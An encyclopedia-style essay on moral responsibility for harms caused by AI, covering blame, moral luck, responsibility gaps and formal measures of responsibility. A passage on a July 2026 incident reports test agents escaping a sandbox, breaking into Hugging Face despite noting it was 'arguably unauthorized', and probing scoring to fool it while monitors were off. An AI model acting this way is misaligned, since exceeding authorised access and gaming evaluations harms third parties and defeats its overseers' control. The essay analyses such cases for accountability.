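# Moral responsibility for what AI does: builders, funders, critics, warners and bystanders

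## What it means to be responsible for an outcome

Moral responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of who deserves blame, who owes an explanation and who should pay when an AI system harms people or puts them in danger. It belongs to applied ethics and overlaps with law. Philosophers developed most of its concepts long before AI, by thinking about careless drivers, poisoners, wartime collaborators and badly run companies. These concepts are harder to apply to AI, mainly because so many people play some part in what a system does. Engineers and executives build it, investors fund it, commentators argue over whether it is dangerous, and a far larger public uses it or lives alongside it.

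Arguments about who is responsible for what AI does often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes six, including a ship's captain's duty to look after the crew and the sense in which a drought is responsible for a famine, which is causal and carries no blame. Five senses matter most after a harm, and a person can be responsible in one of them but not the others.

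### Five senses of "responsible"

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a party guest who knocks a vase to the floor. The guest is part of the causal explanation of why it broke, and a cat that did the same thing would be too.

A host who angrily asks who is responsible for the vase usually wants more than a causal explanation. *Blameworthiness*, or culpability, means deserving blame, and it depends on what a person knew, intended and could control. A guest who bumped the vase out of malice deserves blame, but a guest who was shoved into it doesn't.

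*Answerability* means owing the people affected an explanation of one's part in an outcome, even where one is not to blame. The shoved guest still owes the host an explanation of how the vase came to fall. Philosophers also use the word more narrowly. David Shoemaker, for instance, applies it to assessments of a person's evaluative judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

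*Liability* means having to bear the cost of a harm or its repair. People who are liable are often at fault, but they don't have to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of Anglo-American law, which sometimes makes parents pay for harm their young children cause.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on. Anyone at the party who notices broken china near a barefoot child should pick it up, including guests who were in another room when it fell. Philosophers disagree about who acquires such duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) contrasts the people who caused the harm with the people best able to put it right, who are often not the same.

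It is easy to confuse one sense of responsibility with another. Suppose someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that there was no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the lack of warning casts doubt on whether this person deserves blame, but not on whether they caused the explosion. It is also a mistake to conclude that someone who was not to blame owes nobody an explanation or compensation.

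### What it takes to deserve blame

P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" tied blame to resentment and similar attitudes, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. An injury done out of contempt causes a very different grievance from the same injury done by accident, even if both hurt equally. An earlier view treats blame as a tool for influencing people. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom punishment or reward would usefully influence, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar account in 1961. Critics object that this view could, in unusual cases, justify blaming people who everyone knows are innocent. The view is also easy to confuse with forward-looking responsibility, but Schlick was giving a reason for blaming people, whereas a person can have a forward-looking duty, such as a duty to clean up, without anybody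 blaming them.

Philosophers usually name two conditions and hold that a person must meet both to deserve blame. The control condition is that the person acted freely enough, and the knowledge condition is that they were suitably aware of what they were doing.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can have enough control over an action to be responsible for it even if they could not have done anything else. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and stands ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones wavers. Jones goes ahead unprompted, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible for it because he did it for his own reasons. Critics doubt that the example can work without either assuming that everything Jones does is causally determined, which is part of what is in dispute, or leaving him some alternative.

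*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, John might need to be aware of four things, though not everyone accepts all of them: that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it, that this is wrong (or at least has the features that make it wrong), that it could hurt her, and that he could leave the button alone.

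"Knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for this condition, because belief can be enough to meet it. In an example of Gideon Rosen's, a man called Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the powder is real. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't strictly know that he was poisoning her, but he is no less guilty, because he believed he was.

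Philosophers disagree about how specific the belief has to be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas hold that John must have believed that this very kind of injury could result. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini are among those who think it enough to believe that somebody might get hurt. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer who feared disaster in general, but never imagined the particular disaster that happened, would meet only the looser requirement.

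Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person when it is their own fault. Holly Smith calls the act that produces such ignorance a "benighting act". John might have thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning that the button starts the treadmill. Zimmerman and others argue from this that people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose. They say John is blameworthy for throwing away the booklet only if he was aware at the time that doing so was wrong, or if his ignorance of that came from an earlier blameworthy act, which must pass the same test. Few careless people would meet this standard. Opponents reply that it would let people escape blame by never thinking about whether what they do is wrong, and that beliefs at the back of a person's mind can count as awareness. This reply seems right for ordinary carelessness, but it helps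 less with the kind of risk that van de Poel and Sand discuss, which nobody could have discovered before it came about.

A person accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification or an excuse. Suppose John starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she breaks her arm. If he did it to get her out of the way of a bullet, he has a justification, because he did nothing wrong in the circumstances. If he mistook the button for a light switch and had no reason to think otherwise, he has an excuse, because he acted wrongly but does not deserve blame. People who build risky technology can use either defence, but it is hard to use both. Those who say "the benefits were worth the risk" are offering a justification and admitting that they knew about the risk, so they cannot easily offer the excuse "we had no idea this could happen". Neither defence settles who pays for treating Mary's arm.

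### Scope, degree and luck

Two people can both deserve blame but differ in what they are to blame for or in how much blame they deserve. Following Zimmerman, philosophers call these the scope and the degree of blame. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, illustrate the difference with a broken promise. The scope is breaking the promise, and it stays the same in every version of the example. The degree depends on whether the person meant to break the promise, or could have foreseen when making it that they would break it.

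The distinction is most useful when luck affects the outcome. Most people accept, when they hear it stated, that nobody should be judged for what they could not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. It follows that two people who differ only in things outside their control should be judged morally the same. Yet people constantly break this rule, for example by blaming a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet missed because the target tripped. This is called moral luck: factors outside a person's control seem to change what the person is to blame for.

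Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in a 1976 essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces. One of his examples is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, and he may want to make some kind of amends. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". Other people will rightly try to talk the driver out of it, but they would have some doubts about him if they succeeded too easily. Williams adds that people can recognise a need to pay for damage they did involuntarily without feeling agent-regret, because it would be unfair to leave the cost with the person who suffered the damage.

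So the lorry driver is causally responsible and answerable, and he may be liable, but he is not blameworthy. Collins and de Haan say that the child's death lies within the scope of what he can be assessed for, but his degree of blame is zero. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, does not count the case as moral bad luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself for.

Nagel then supposes that the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked, and that this contributed to the child's death. Now the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over where children run. This raises the question of whether, if two drivers are equally careless and only one hits somebody, that driver deserves more blame.

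Nagel thinks that we ordinarily answer yes and that this can't be satisfactorily reconciled with the Control Principle. He suggests that culpability seems to correspond to a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, that can't be quite right, because a driver who hurt nobody would have zero culpability, and Nagel expects such a driver to face some reproach. Zimmerman answers that the driver who hits the child is to blame for more things but is not more to blame. Joel Feinberg said much the same in 1970 about people who drive home drunk, arguing that the one who crashes is guilty of more than the others but not necessarily more guilty.

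Some experimental evidence favours Zimmerman and Feinberg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that used pairs of stories differing only in how things turned out. People who compared both stories tended to find the two agents equally blameworthy. People who read only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they judged that agent more negligent. They seem to have inferred carelessness from the harm. Experiments like these can't settle what people ought to think, but they are a good reason to look at what a person knew and did before a disaster, rather than infer carelessness from its size alone.

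The case of the driver who hits nobody is relevant to AI because developers have exposed people to some risks that have not yet caused harm. If Zimmerman is right, a developer whose risks harm no one is to blame for fewer things than one whose risks do, but is just as much to blame.

The distinction may be a little too neat. Collins and de Haan accept it but argue that its two parts are not wholly independent when people do harm in groups. They imagine a man who goes along with whatever his group does. In one version the group steals a wallet, and in the other it commits genocide. It would be bizarre to say that he could be as blameworthy for the theft as for the genocide. They propose that the harm the group does sets a range of blameworthiness, and his own choices determine where he falls within it. With invented numbers, the range might run from 1 to 20 for the wallet and from 2,000 to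 3,000 for the genocide. So luck in how much harm the group does still affects his degree of blameworthiness, because it moves the limits of the range.

Luck also determines which moral tests a person faces. Nagel's example is the officer in a concentration camp who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. An investor whom no reckless company ever approached has had good luck of this kind, on a smaller scale. Nagel holds that people are accountable for what they actually do. Zimmerman holds that someone who would freely have done the same wrong is just as blameworthy, even if there is nothing to blame them for. This view is hard to accept, and even harder to apply because we know so little about what others would have done.

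Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with a claim on him in order to make great art. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so the painter cannot know when he chooses whether he is justified. Even success would not give him a right to have the people he left accept his justification, and they might still have good grounds to reproach him.

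### Five roles and an invented case

People connected with a harm caused by AI fall roughly into five roles. Builders design, train and release the systems, or run the organisations that do. Funders pay for the work. Dismissive critics ridicule warnings about the work, rather than simply disagreeing with them. Warners say publicly or inside an organisation that the work is dangerous. Bystanders do none of these things, though some could influence the outcome as users, voters or officials.

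Builder, funder, critic, warner and bystander are roles, and one person can hold several. The founder of an AI company can also warn about AI, and an investor can also be a dismissive critic who ridicules the people who warn. Some roles come with duties. Tognazzini calls these role responsibilities, such as those of a parent or a president, and notes that neglecting them can make a person responsible in other senses for what follows. An official who stands by may therefore bear more responsibility than a private citizen who does the same.

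In a hypothetical case involving all the roles, a company releases an AI agent, a system that can carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent disables a hospital's network, and ten patients die.

Before the release, the company's founder had said publicly that the chance of disaster was 10%. Two investment funds had paid for the work. A newspaper columnist had mocked the people who warned about it. One of the company's engineers had objected to the work but stayed, and another had resigned and gone public. A legislator had let a bill on AI safety lapse.

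The founder and the engineer who stayed are both builders who also gave a warning. The engineer who left used to be a builder. The legislator is a bystander who has a vote.

Several facts that might matter are missing. Nobody has said what the founder meant by "disaster", or whether it included a hospital losing its network. The two funds may have known different amounts about the danger. We don't know what the columnist had read before mocking the warnings, how the engineer worded the objection or who heard it, or whether passing the bill would have stopped the release.

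## When an AI system does the harm: too few people to blame, or too many

Suppose that nobody at the company in the hospital case told the agent to disable the network or predicted that it would. The founder feared a disaster, but not this one. Some philosophers hold that nobody then deserves blame for the ten deaths. Others say the difficulty is that dozens of people contributed to what happened, and it is hard to identify which of them were at fault.

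### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which no one meets the conditions of blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. A system that learns gets much of its behaviour from data and experience, so the people who build and use it cannot control or foresee everything it does.
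3. Some of the harms it causes therefore lie outside what any of these people controlled or could foresee.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for those harms.

Matthias's statement of the problem, quoted in Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, is that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Sparrow's example is a weapon that picks its own targets and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict what it would do, the commander who sent it out did not choose that target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. As Oimann and Tollon summarise Sparrow, the weapon is autonomous enough to excuse the people around it but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself.

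Few people dispute the fourth step for today's systems. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) gives a common reason: responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and AI systems lack it.

The third step is much easier to doubt. Someone who lets a biting dog loose in a playground can't control which child it bites, but they control whether it is loose and know roughly what could happen. Developers are often in a similar position. How often the third step holds depends on how specific a person's foresight has to be. On Zimmerman and Vargas's strict view, gaps will be common. On the looser view, a gap arises only when nobody had any reason to fear the harm, and such harms should become rarer as people document how these systems fail.

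Oimann and Tollon sort the replies to Matthias into three strategies. Some philosophers argue that somebody does meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Some say that these harms are accidents and that wanting to punish someone for them is misguided. Others want to change the conditions. Oimann and Tollon also found no author who both believed in the responsibility gap and shared Strawson's view that our practices of holding people responsible settle who is responsible. This is as one would expect, since people who hold that view can respond to a new kind of harm by changing the practice.

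### Many hands

Dennis Thompson described another difficulty in 1980, the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that she listed it first among four barriers to accountability. Another was the habit of blaming the computer.

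A large AI project can have both problems at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. If a hobbyist working alone trains a learning system and it does something harmful that nobody could have expected, there may be a responsibility gap even though only one person was involved. If forty people build an ordinary, fully predictable hospital pump and let through a fault that several of them knew about and could have fixed, those several may deserve blame, but an investigator can't tell who they are.

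The two problems also call for different remedies. If the pump's makers had kept good records of who approved what, the investigator could find the people at fault, but no records could show that the hobbyist foresaw an unforeseeable harm. Oimann and Tollon similarly deny that tracing every causal link would close a responsibility gap.

Training makes individual contributions harder to tell apart. Singhal points out that the people who produced a model's data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles all shape one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A single refusal or mistake can reflect all of their work.

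### Answerable without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap by asking who is answerable rather than who is blameworthy. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this *strict* answerability. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, because he ran over the child and every driver has a duty to try not to hit people. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. Kiener thinks something as short as "I did my best, but I failed" might do.

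Strict answerability is less demanding than strict liability in law, under which a company pays even if it took every precaution. A strictly answerable person can escape blame by explaining that they took every precaution.

Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not answerable at all, because the death does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener argues otherwise, starting from the legal philosopher John Gardner's remark that a reason someone fails to act on "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, or make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise, even if the parent was justified in staying at home.

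Kiener then asks what the next best thing is for the driver. The driver has to acknowledge his part in the death and explain himself when the family asks. Shrugging the death off as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect the family and do them a further injury, which Kiener calls expressive harm.

A weak point in this argument is that the parent left something undone and the driver apparently did not. Kiener replies that the driver fell short in a different sense, because his precautions were meant to prevent exactly this and failed. Whether that counts as an unmet reason depends on what the driver had reason to do. The argument succeeds if he had reason to avoid killing anyone, but not if he only had reason to take care, since he did take care. Kiener offers the argument as the best explanation of what we think about such cases, not as a proof, and I suspect most readers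 will accept it because it would be so callous for the driver to shrug off the death.

Kiener applies the idea to AI by imagining Carol, who designs the software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns one. The software speeds up on a clear road but occasionally mistakes a short break in fog for clear conditions. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan each contributed to it and each had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable.

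Carol and Dan would both still be answerable if more people were involved. Kiener agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility is not divided into smaller shares as more people join in. How much Carol and Dan each caused may affect how pressing their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one. Someone who contributed nothing to a harm is not answerable for it. Carol would be in that position if she had only written a faulty backup system that would have caused the crash had Dan's settings not caused it first.

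Engineers, testers, compliance officers, executives and users all have some duty to guard against the harms an AI system might do, so many people are likely to be answerable when it does harm. Kiener calls this *responsibility abundance* and thinks it creates a dilemma, because nobody could get an answer from everyone, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. One way out is for someone, such as an executive, to take responsibility by declaring it. Others can then demand answers from that person without treating anyone unfairly, but this depends on someone volunteering.

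People who want someone to blame may find this unsatisfying. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports John Danaher's warning that the public looks to the law to manage its urge for retribution, and that trust in the law could suffer if AI causes harms for which nobody can fairly be punished. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but there is no gap because nobody needs to be. Once there is a fair practice of answering for harm, he sees no further need for blame unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. Gogoshin goes further and argues that blame was a flawed practice long before AI, but accepts that people who do grave and malicious harm cannot simply get away with it.

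Kiener seems right about people who took every care, however badly the parents may want to blame the driver. If the driver had skipped the brake check, an explanation would not be enough, and Kiener would agree. So it is important to find out whether the people involved took every care, but those who owe the explanation usually hold the evidence.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched packages from outside, then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Outside investigators counted 700 agents in the attack, according to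 Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

At first, this looks like the situation Matthias described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed", and nothing published suggests that anyone at the company chose Hugging Face as a target. The absence of a human hacker also creates a legal difficulty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have fallen under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a person had carried them out, and asks whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

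But OpenAI's staff controlled a good deal. They had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and they ran the test without the safeguards used in the public versions. They let the agents work at great length on tasks that might have no solution; OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The company also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on this test. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

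There had also been warnings. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI staff, had reported that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones they were assigned. One model captured 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 did not count because it had got in by another route. This is fairly weak evidence of foresight, because attacking the wrong part of a test is very different from attacking another company. Stronger evidence came in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

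That observation did not reach the people who needed it. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the package software. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the software, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident. This is a problem of many hands, in which some people had the knowledge and others had the control. The company as a whole had plenty of both, but perhaps no single person had enough of both to deserve much blame. Or perhaps somebody failed to pass on a warning or ask an obvious question; OpenAI's account does not show which.

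The agents' records are some evidence against the claim that a machine can't deserve blame. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but found reasons to go ahead, while others declined to take part because it was unethical. If a human hacker had written such notes, they would be damning evidence that the hacker knew what they were doing. Killoran and Park answer that a system can imitate intentional action without having any moral capacity. Even if they are wrong, blaming the agents would achieve little, because what the agents knew does not excuse the people who left the monitors off.

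OpenAI has answered for quite a lot by Kiener's standard. It admitted its part the day after it made the connection, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and published a 37-page report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record. OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents were after the test's solutions, but this needed correcting. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups it had asked to investigate, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the sightings in late May and the first response to the crash, which matter most for deciding whether any person was at fault.

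The defence that nobody could have expected this will not last long. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic, another AI developer, soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### The strike on Minab

Much less is known about a far worse event, a 2026 military strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. A targeting system, a company that supplied an AI model and military staff were all involved, but it remains unclear what each contributed. The open questions include whether the system proposed the school as a target, whether the model's output affected the choice, what the staff knew about the building, and how carefully anyone checked the target before approving it.

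None of this ignorance amounts to a responsibility gap. An officer who approved a target knowing that nobody had properly checked it meets the conditions for blame, whatever the software did.

The case also raises a problem for Kiener's argument, which makes the model's supplier answerable for the strike only if the model contributed to it. The supplier may be unable to find out whether the model contributed, and then it can't be shown to owe anyone an answer. Military secrecy may leave the supplier little choice, but then it seems reasonable to ask what arrangements it made, before agreeing to the work, to find out what its system did.

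### Where the blame lands

If a human makes the final decision, that human is the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a crash. An officer who approves targets from a machine's list could easily become a moral crumple zone if the list is long and there is little time to review it.

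An insurer's human reviewers could also be blamed for an algorithm's errors. Killoran and Park describe a 2023 lawsuit in which families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. If the families are right about the algorithm, that defence shifts the blame for its errors to the reviewers.

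Singhal argues that the model itself can now be the crumple zone. Saying that a model "went rogue" describes the failure as the machine's own act and leaves out the people who trained it and set its limits. Coverage of the July break-in offers some support. OpenAI's announcement did not use the phrase, but *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used it the next day. Yet a month later OpenAI was publicly explaining its missing monitors, and journalists were asking what its staff had known. Singhal claims only that the model absorbs blame "in explanation if not in law". A machine has no money or job to lose, so blaming it protects its makers only as long as that explanation satisfies people.

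Experiments on whom people blame have had mixed results. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, review earlier work in which people readily blamed an algorithm for an error. They expected a different result when a person and an AI system work as a team. Across four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. Some read that one member was an AI system, and others that both were human. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a particular human member was, and in some versions they imagined being that person.

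In every experiment, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the other member was a machine. The difference was 7 points in the first experiment (48 against 41) and between 9 and 14 in the rest. It was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information, and held even when participants were judging themselves. Participants in the second experiment also thought the human had more autonomy than the AI system, which accounted for a little under half of the difference in that experiment.

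Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments. Every scenario was an imaginary mistake at a bank, so it is unclear how far the result extends to a hacked company or a bombed school. A bigger limitation is that the slider in most of the experiments ran from one team member to the other, so participants had to divide responsibility like a pie, a view of responsibility that Kiener and Zimmerman reject. Participants also could not assign any responsibility to the company that built the AI system or the bank that used it.

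## How much each person caused

Participants in the bank experiments were asked to divide responsibility as though there were a fixed amount of it. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have other ways of measuring a person's share in a harm, and in several of them the shares don't add up to 100%. The choice of measure matters for AI because many of the people involved can say the same thing would have happened without them.

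### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest test is whether the harm would have happened without what a person did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant test in the criminal and injury law of English-speaking countries. It picks out the difference a person made, which seems to be what we care about. It also gives a sensible answer in the hospital case, where the company counts as a cause because the agent would not have disabled the network if the company had not released it.

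The but-for test goes wrong for the two investment funds. Suppose that either fund's money would have been enough to pay for the agent. The company could then have paid for it even if one fund had not invested, so by the test neither fund contributed to the deaths, even though the company had no other money. Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two people carelessly start fires, and the merged fire burns down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone.

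If two people start separate fires and either fire would have been enough to burn down a house, courts hold both people liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If one of the fires was natural, the person who started the other is almost always still liable. Courts are more lenient about failures to act. If two people each had a duty to prevent a harm, and either one's failure was enough to let it happen, courts mostly hold neither liable. So if one team at an AI company failed to switch on a monitor, and a second team would have ignored its alerts, each might escape liability by pointing to the other. That is hard to accept as a moral verdict, since both teams were careless.

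One repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a person's act is a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The first fund's money and the company's work were together enough to produce the agent, but the company's work alone was not. The first fund's money therefore counts as a cause, and the second's does too for the same reason.

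Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test never defines "enough". In his example, taken from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it look like enough for a death, so Claire seems to count as a cause of a death that David caused. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was already dead by then. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing, because once Pamela had drunk the tea she was going to die whether or not David shot her. He thinks the test needs an explicit model of which events lead to which. Courts would hold David liable for the death and not Claire, though she did try to kill Pamela.

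### A number for each contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. They find the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on a person's act. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Anyone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. One voter switching sides would not have changed the result. But if five others had already switched, the vote would have been 6–5, and that voter's switch would have changed it. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted the other way have a degree of 0.

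The same method works for a lab with two funders, either of whom could have paid for the whole project. The lab gets 1, because nothing would have happened without it. Each funder gets 1/2, because one thing (the other funder's decision) would have to change for the project to depend on that funder. If the project had needed both funders' money, each funder would also get 1.

These figures do not add up to 1. The lab and its two funders come to 2, and the six winning voters to 6. This is a mistake only if responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among people. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends a similar point about good deeds, following the philosopher Derek Parfit. In its example, two people together save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone. The post argues that each rescuer should think of herself as having saved two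 lives, not one, since both of the people they saved would have died without her. In the same way, a funder whose money was essential can't halve its responsibility by pointing out that another funder's money was essential too. Dividing a bill, unlike assigning blame, does require figures that add up to the total, such as Shapley shares, a method from game theory.

The measure also distinguishes people who caused an outcome from people who would have caused it if the others hadn't. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. By the same reasoning, if a lab spent one fund's money while another fund was waiting to replace it, the first fund would get 1/2 and the second 0.

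Halpern admits that the definition is "naive". One weakness is that it counts changes and ignores their size. If two voters back the winner, one with 1,000 votes that can be split between candidates and the other with a single vote, the first gets 1 and the second still gets 1/2, because the first could have split the 1,000 votes so evenly that the single vote decided the result. A very small investor could get 1/2 in the same way, as long as the large investor could have given an amount that left the project just short. If the large investor could only pay for everything or nothing, the small investor gets 0. It seems odd that the small investor's score should depend so much on what the large investor could have done. Halpern suggests giving people different weights, but somebody would then have to choose them.

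### Adding what people believed and what it would have cost

A person's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what they knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have, given their information. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a funder might think there is an even chance that a second funder will also pay for the whole project. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 if it paid alone and 1/2 if both paid, so its degree of blame is the average, 3/4.

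This still leaves out what else the person could have done and how hard it would have been. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They start with how much more likely the act made the harm than some alternative would have, and then reduce that figure if the alternative would have cost the person more:

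blameworthiness = (increase in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses someone for rejecting an alternative. The calculation is repeated for every alternative, and the highest result is used. Cost matters because of cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. By doing nothing, he made certain a death he could have prevented, but few people would blame him much for it.

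Suppose the founder in the hospital case thought that immediate release carried a 10% chance of disaster, and that six more months of testing would have cut this to 4%. Compared with immediate release, testing would have cost 20 units more and cancelling the product 70 more, and N is 100. The founder's blameworthiness is 0.06 × 80/100, or 0.048, relative to testing, and 0.10 × 30/100, or 0.03, relative to cancelling, which would have removed the risk. The overall figure is the higher of the two, 0.048, so the founder is mainly to blame for not testing longer.

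That small number measures how much the founder's choice affected the chance of the harm. It would be the same for ten deaths as for ten scratched cars, so it doesn't mean that the founder did something only slightly wrong. It also depends heavily on N, which someone has to choose.

A person can be judged by chances other than the ones they had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him. They would judge him by the chances he would have estimated if he had read them. On this view, a founder who never asked the company's engineers about the risk would not get a lower figure for sincerely believing the risk was zero.

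The measure gives a stranger result when many people do the same thing. In another of their examples, a group of fishermen will lose next year's fishing if more than a couple of them overfish. They all do, and the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would almost certainly have saved nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to zero. Yet the group could easily have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting" and leave open how to assign the group's blame to its members.

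### Procedures that spread responsibility or lose it

An organisation can avoid some of this trouble by choosing carefully how it makes decisions, and two papers from 2025 work out how much. Both count a person as responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. By this strict standard, nobody is responsible for the result of a simultaneous 6–5 vote, since no voter could have guaranteed a different one, whereas Chockler and Halpern give each of the six winning voters a degree of responsibility of 1.

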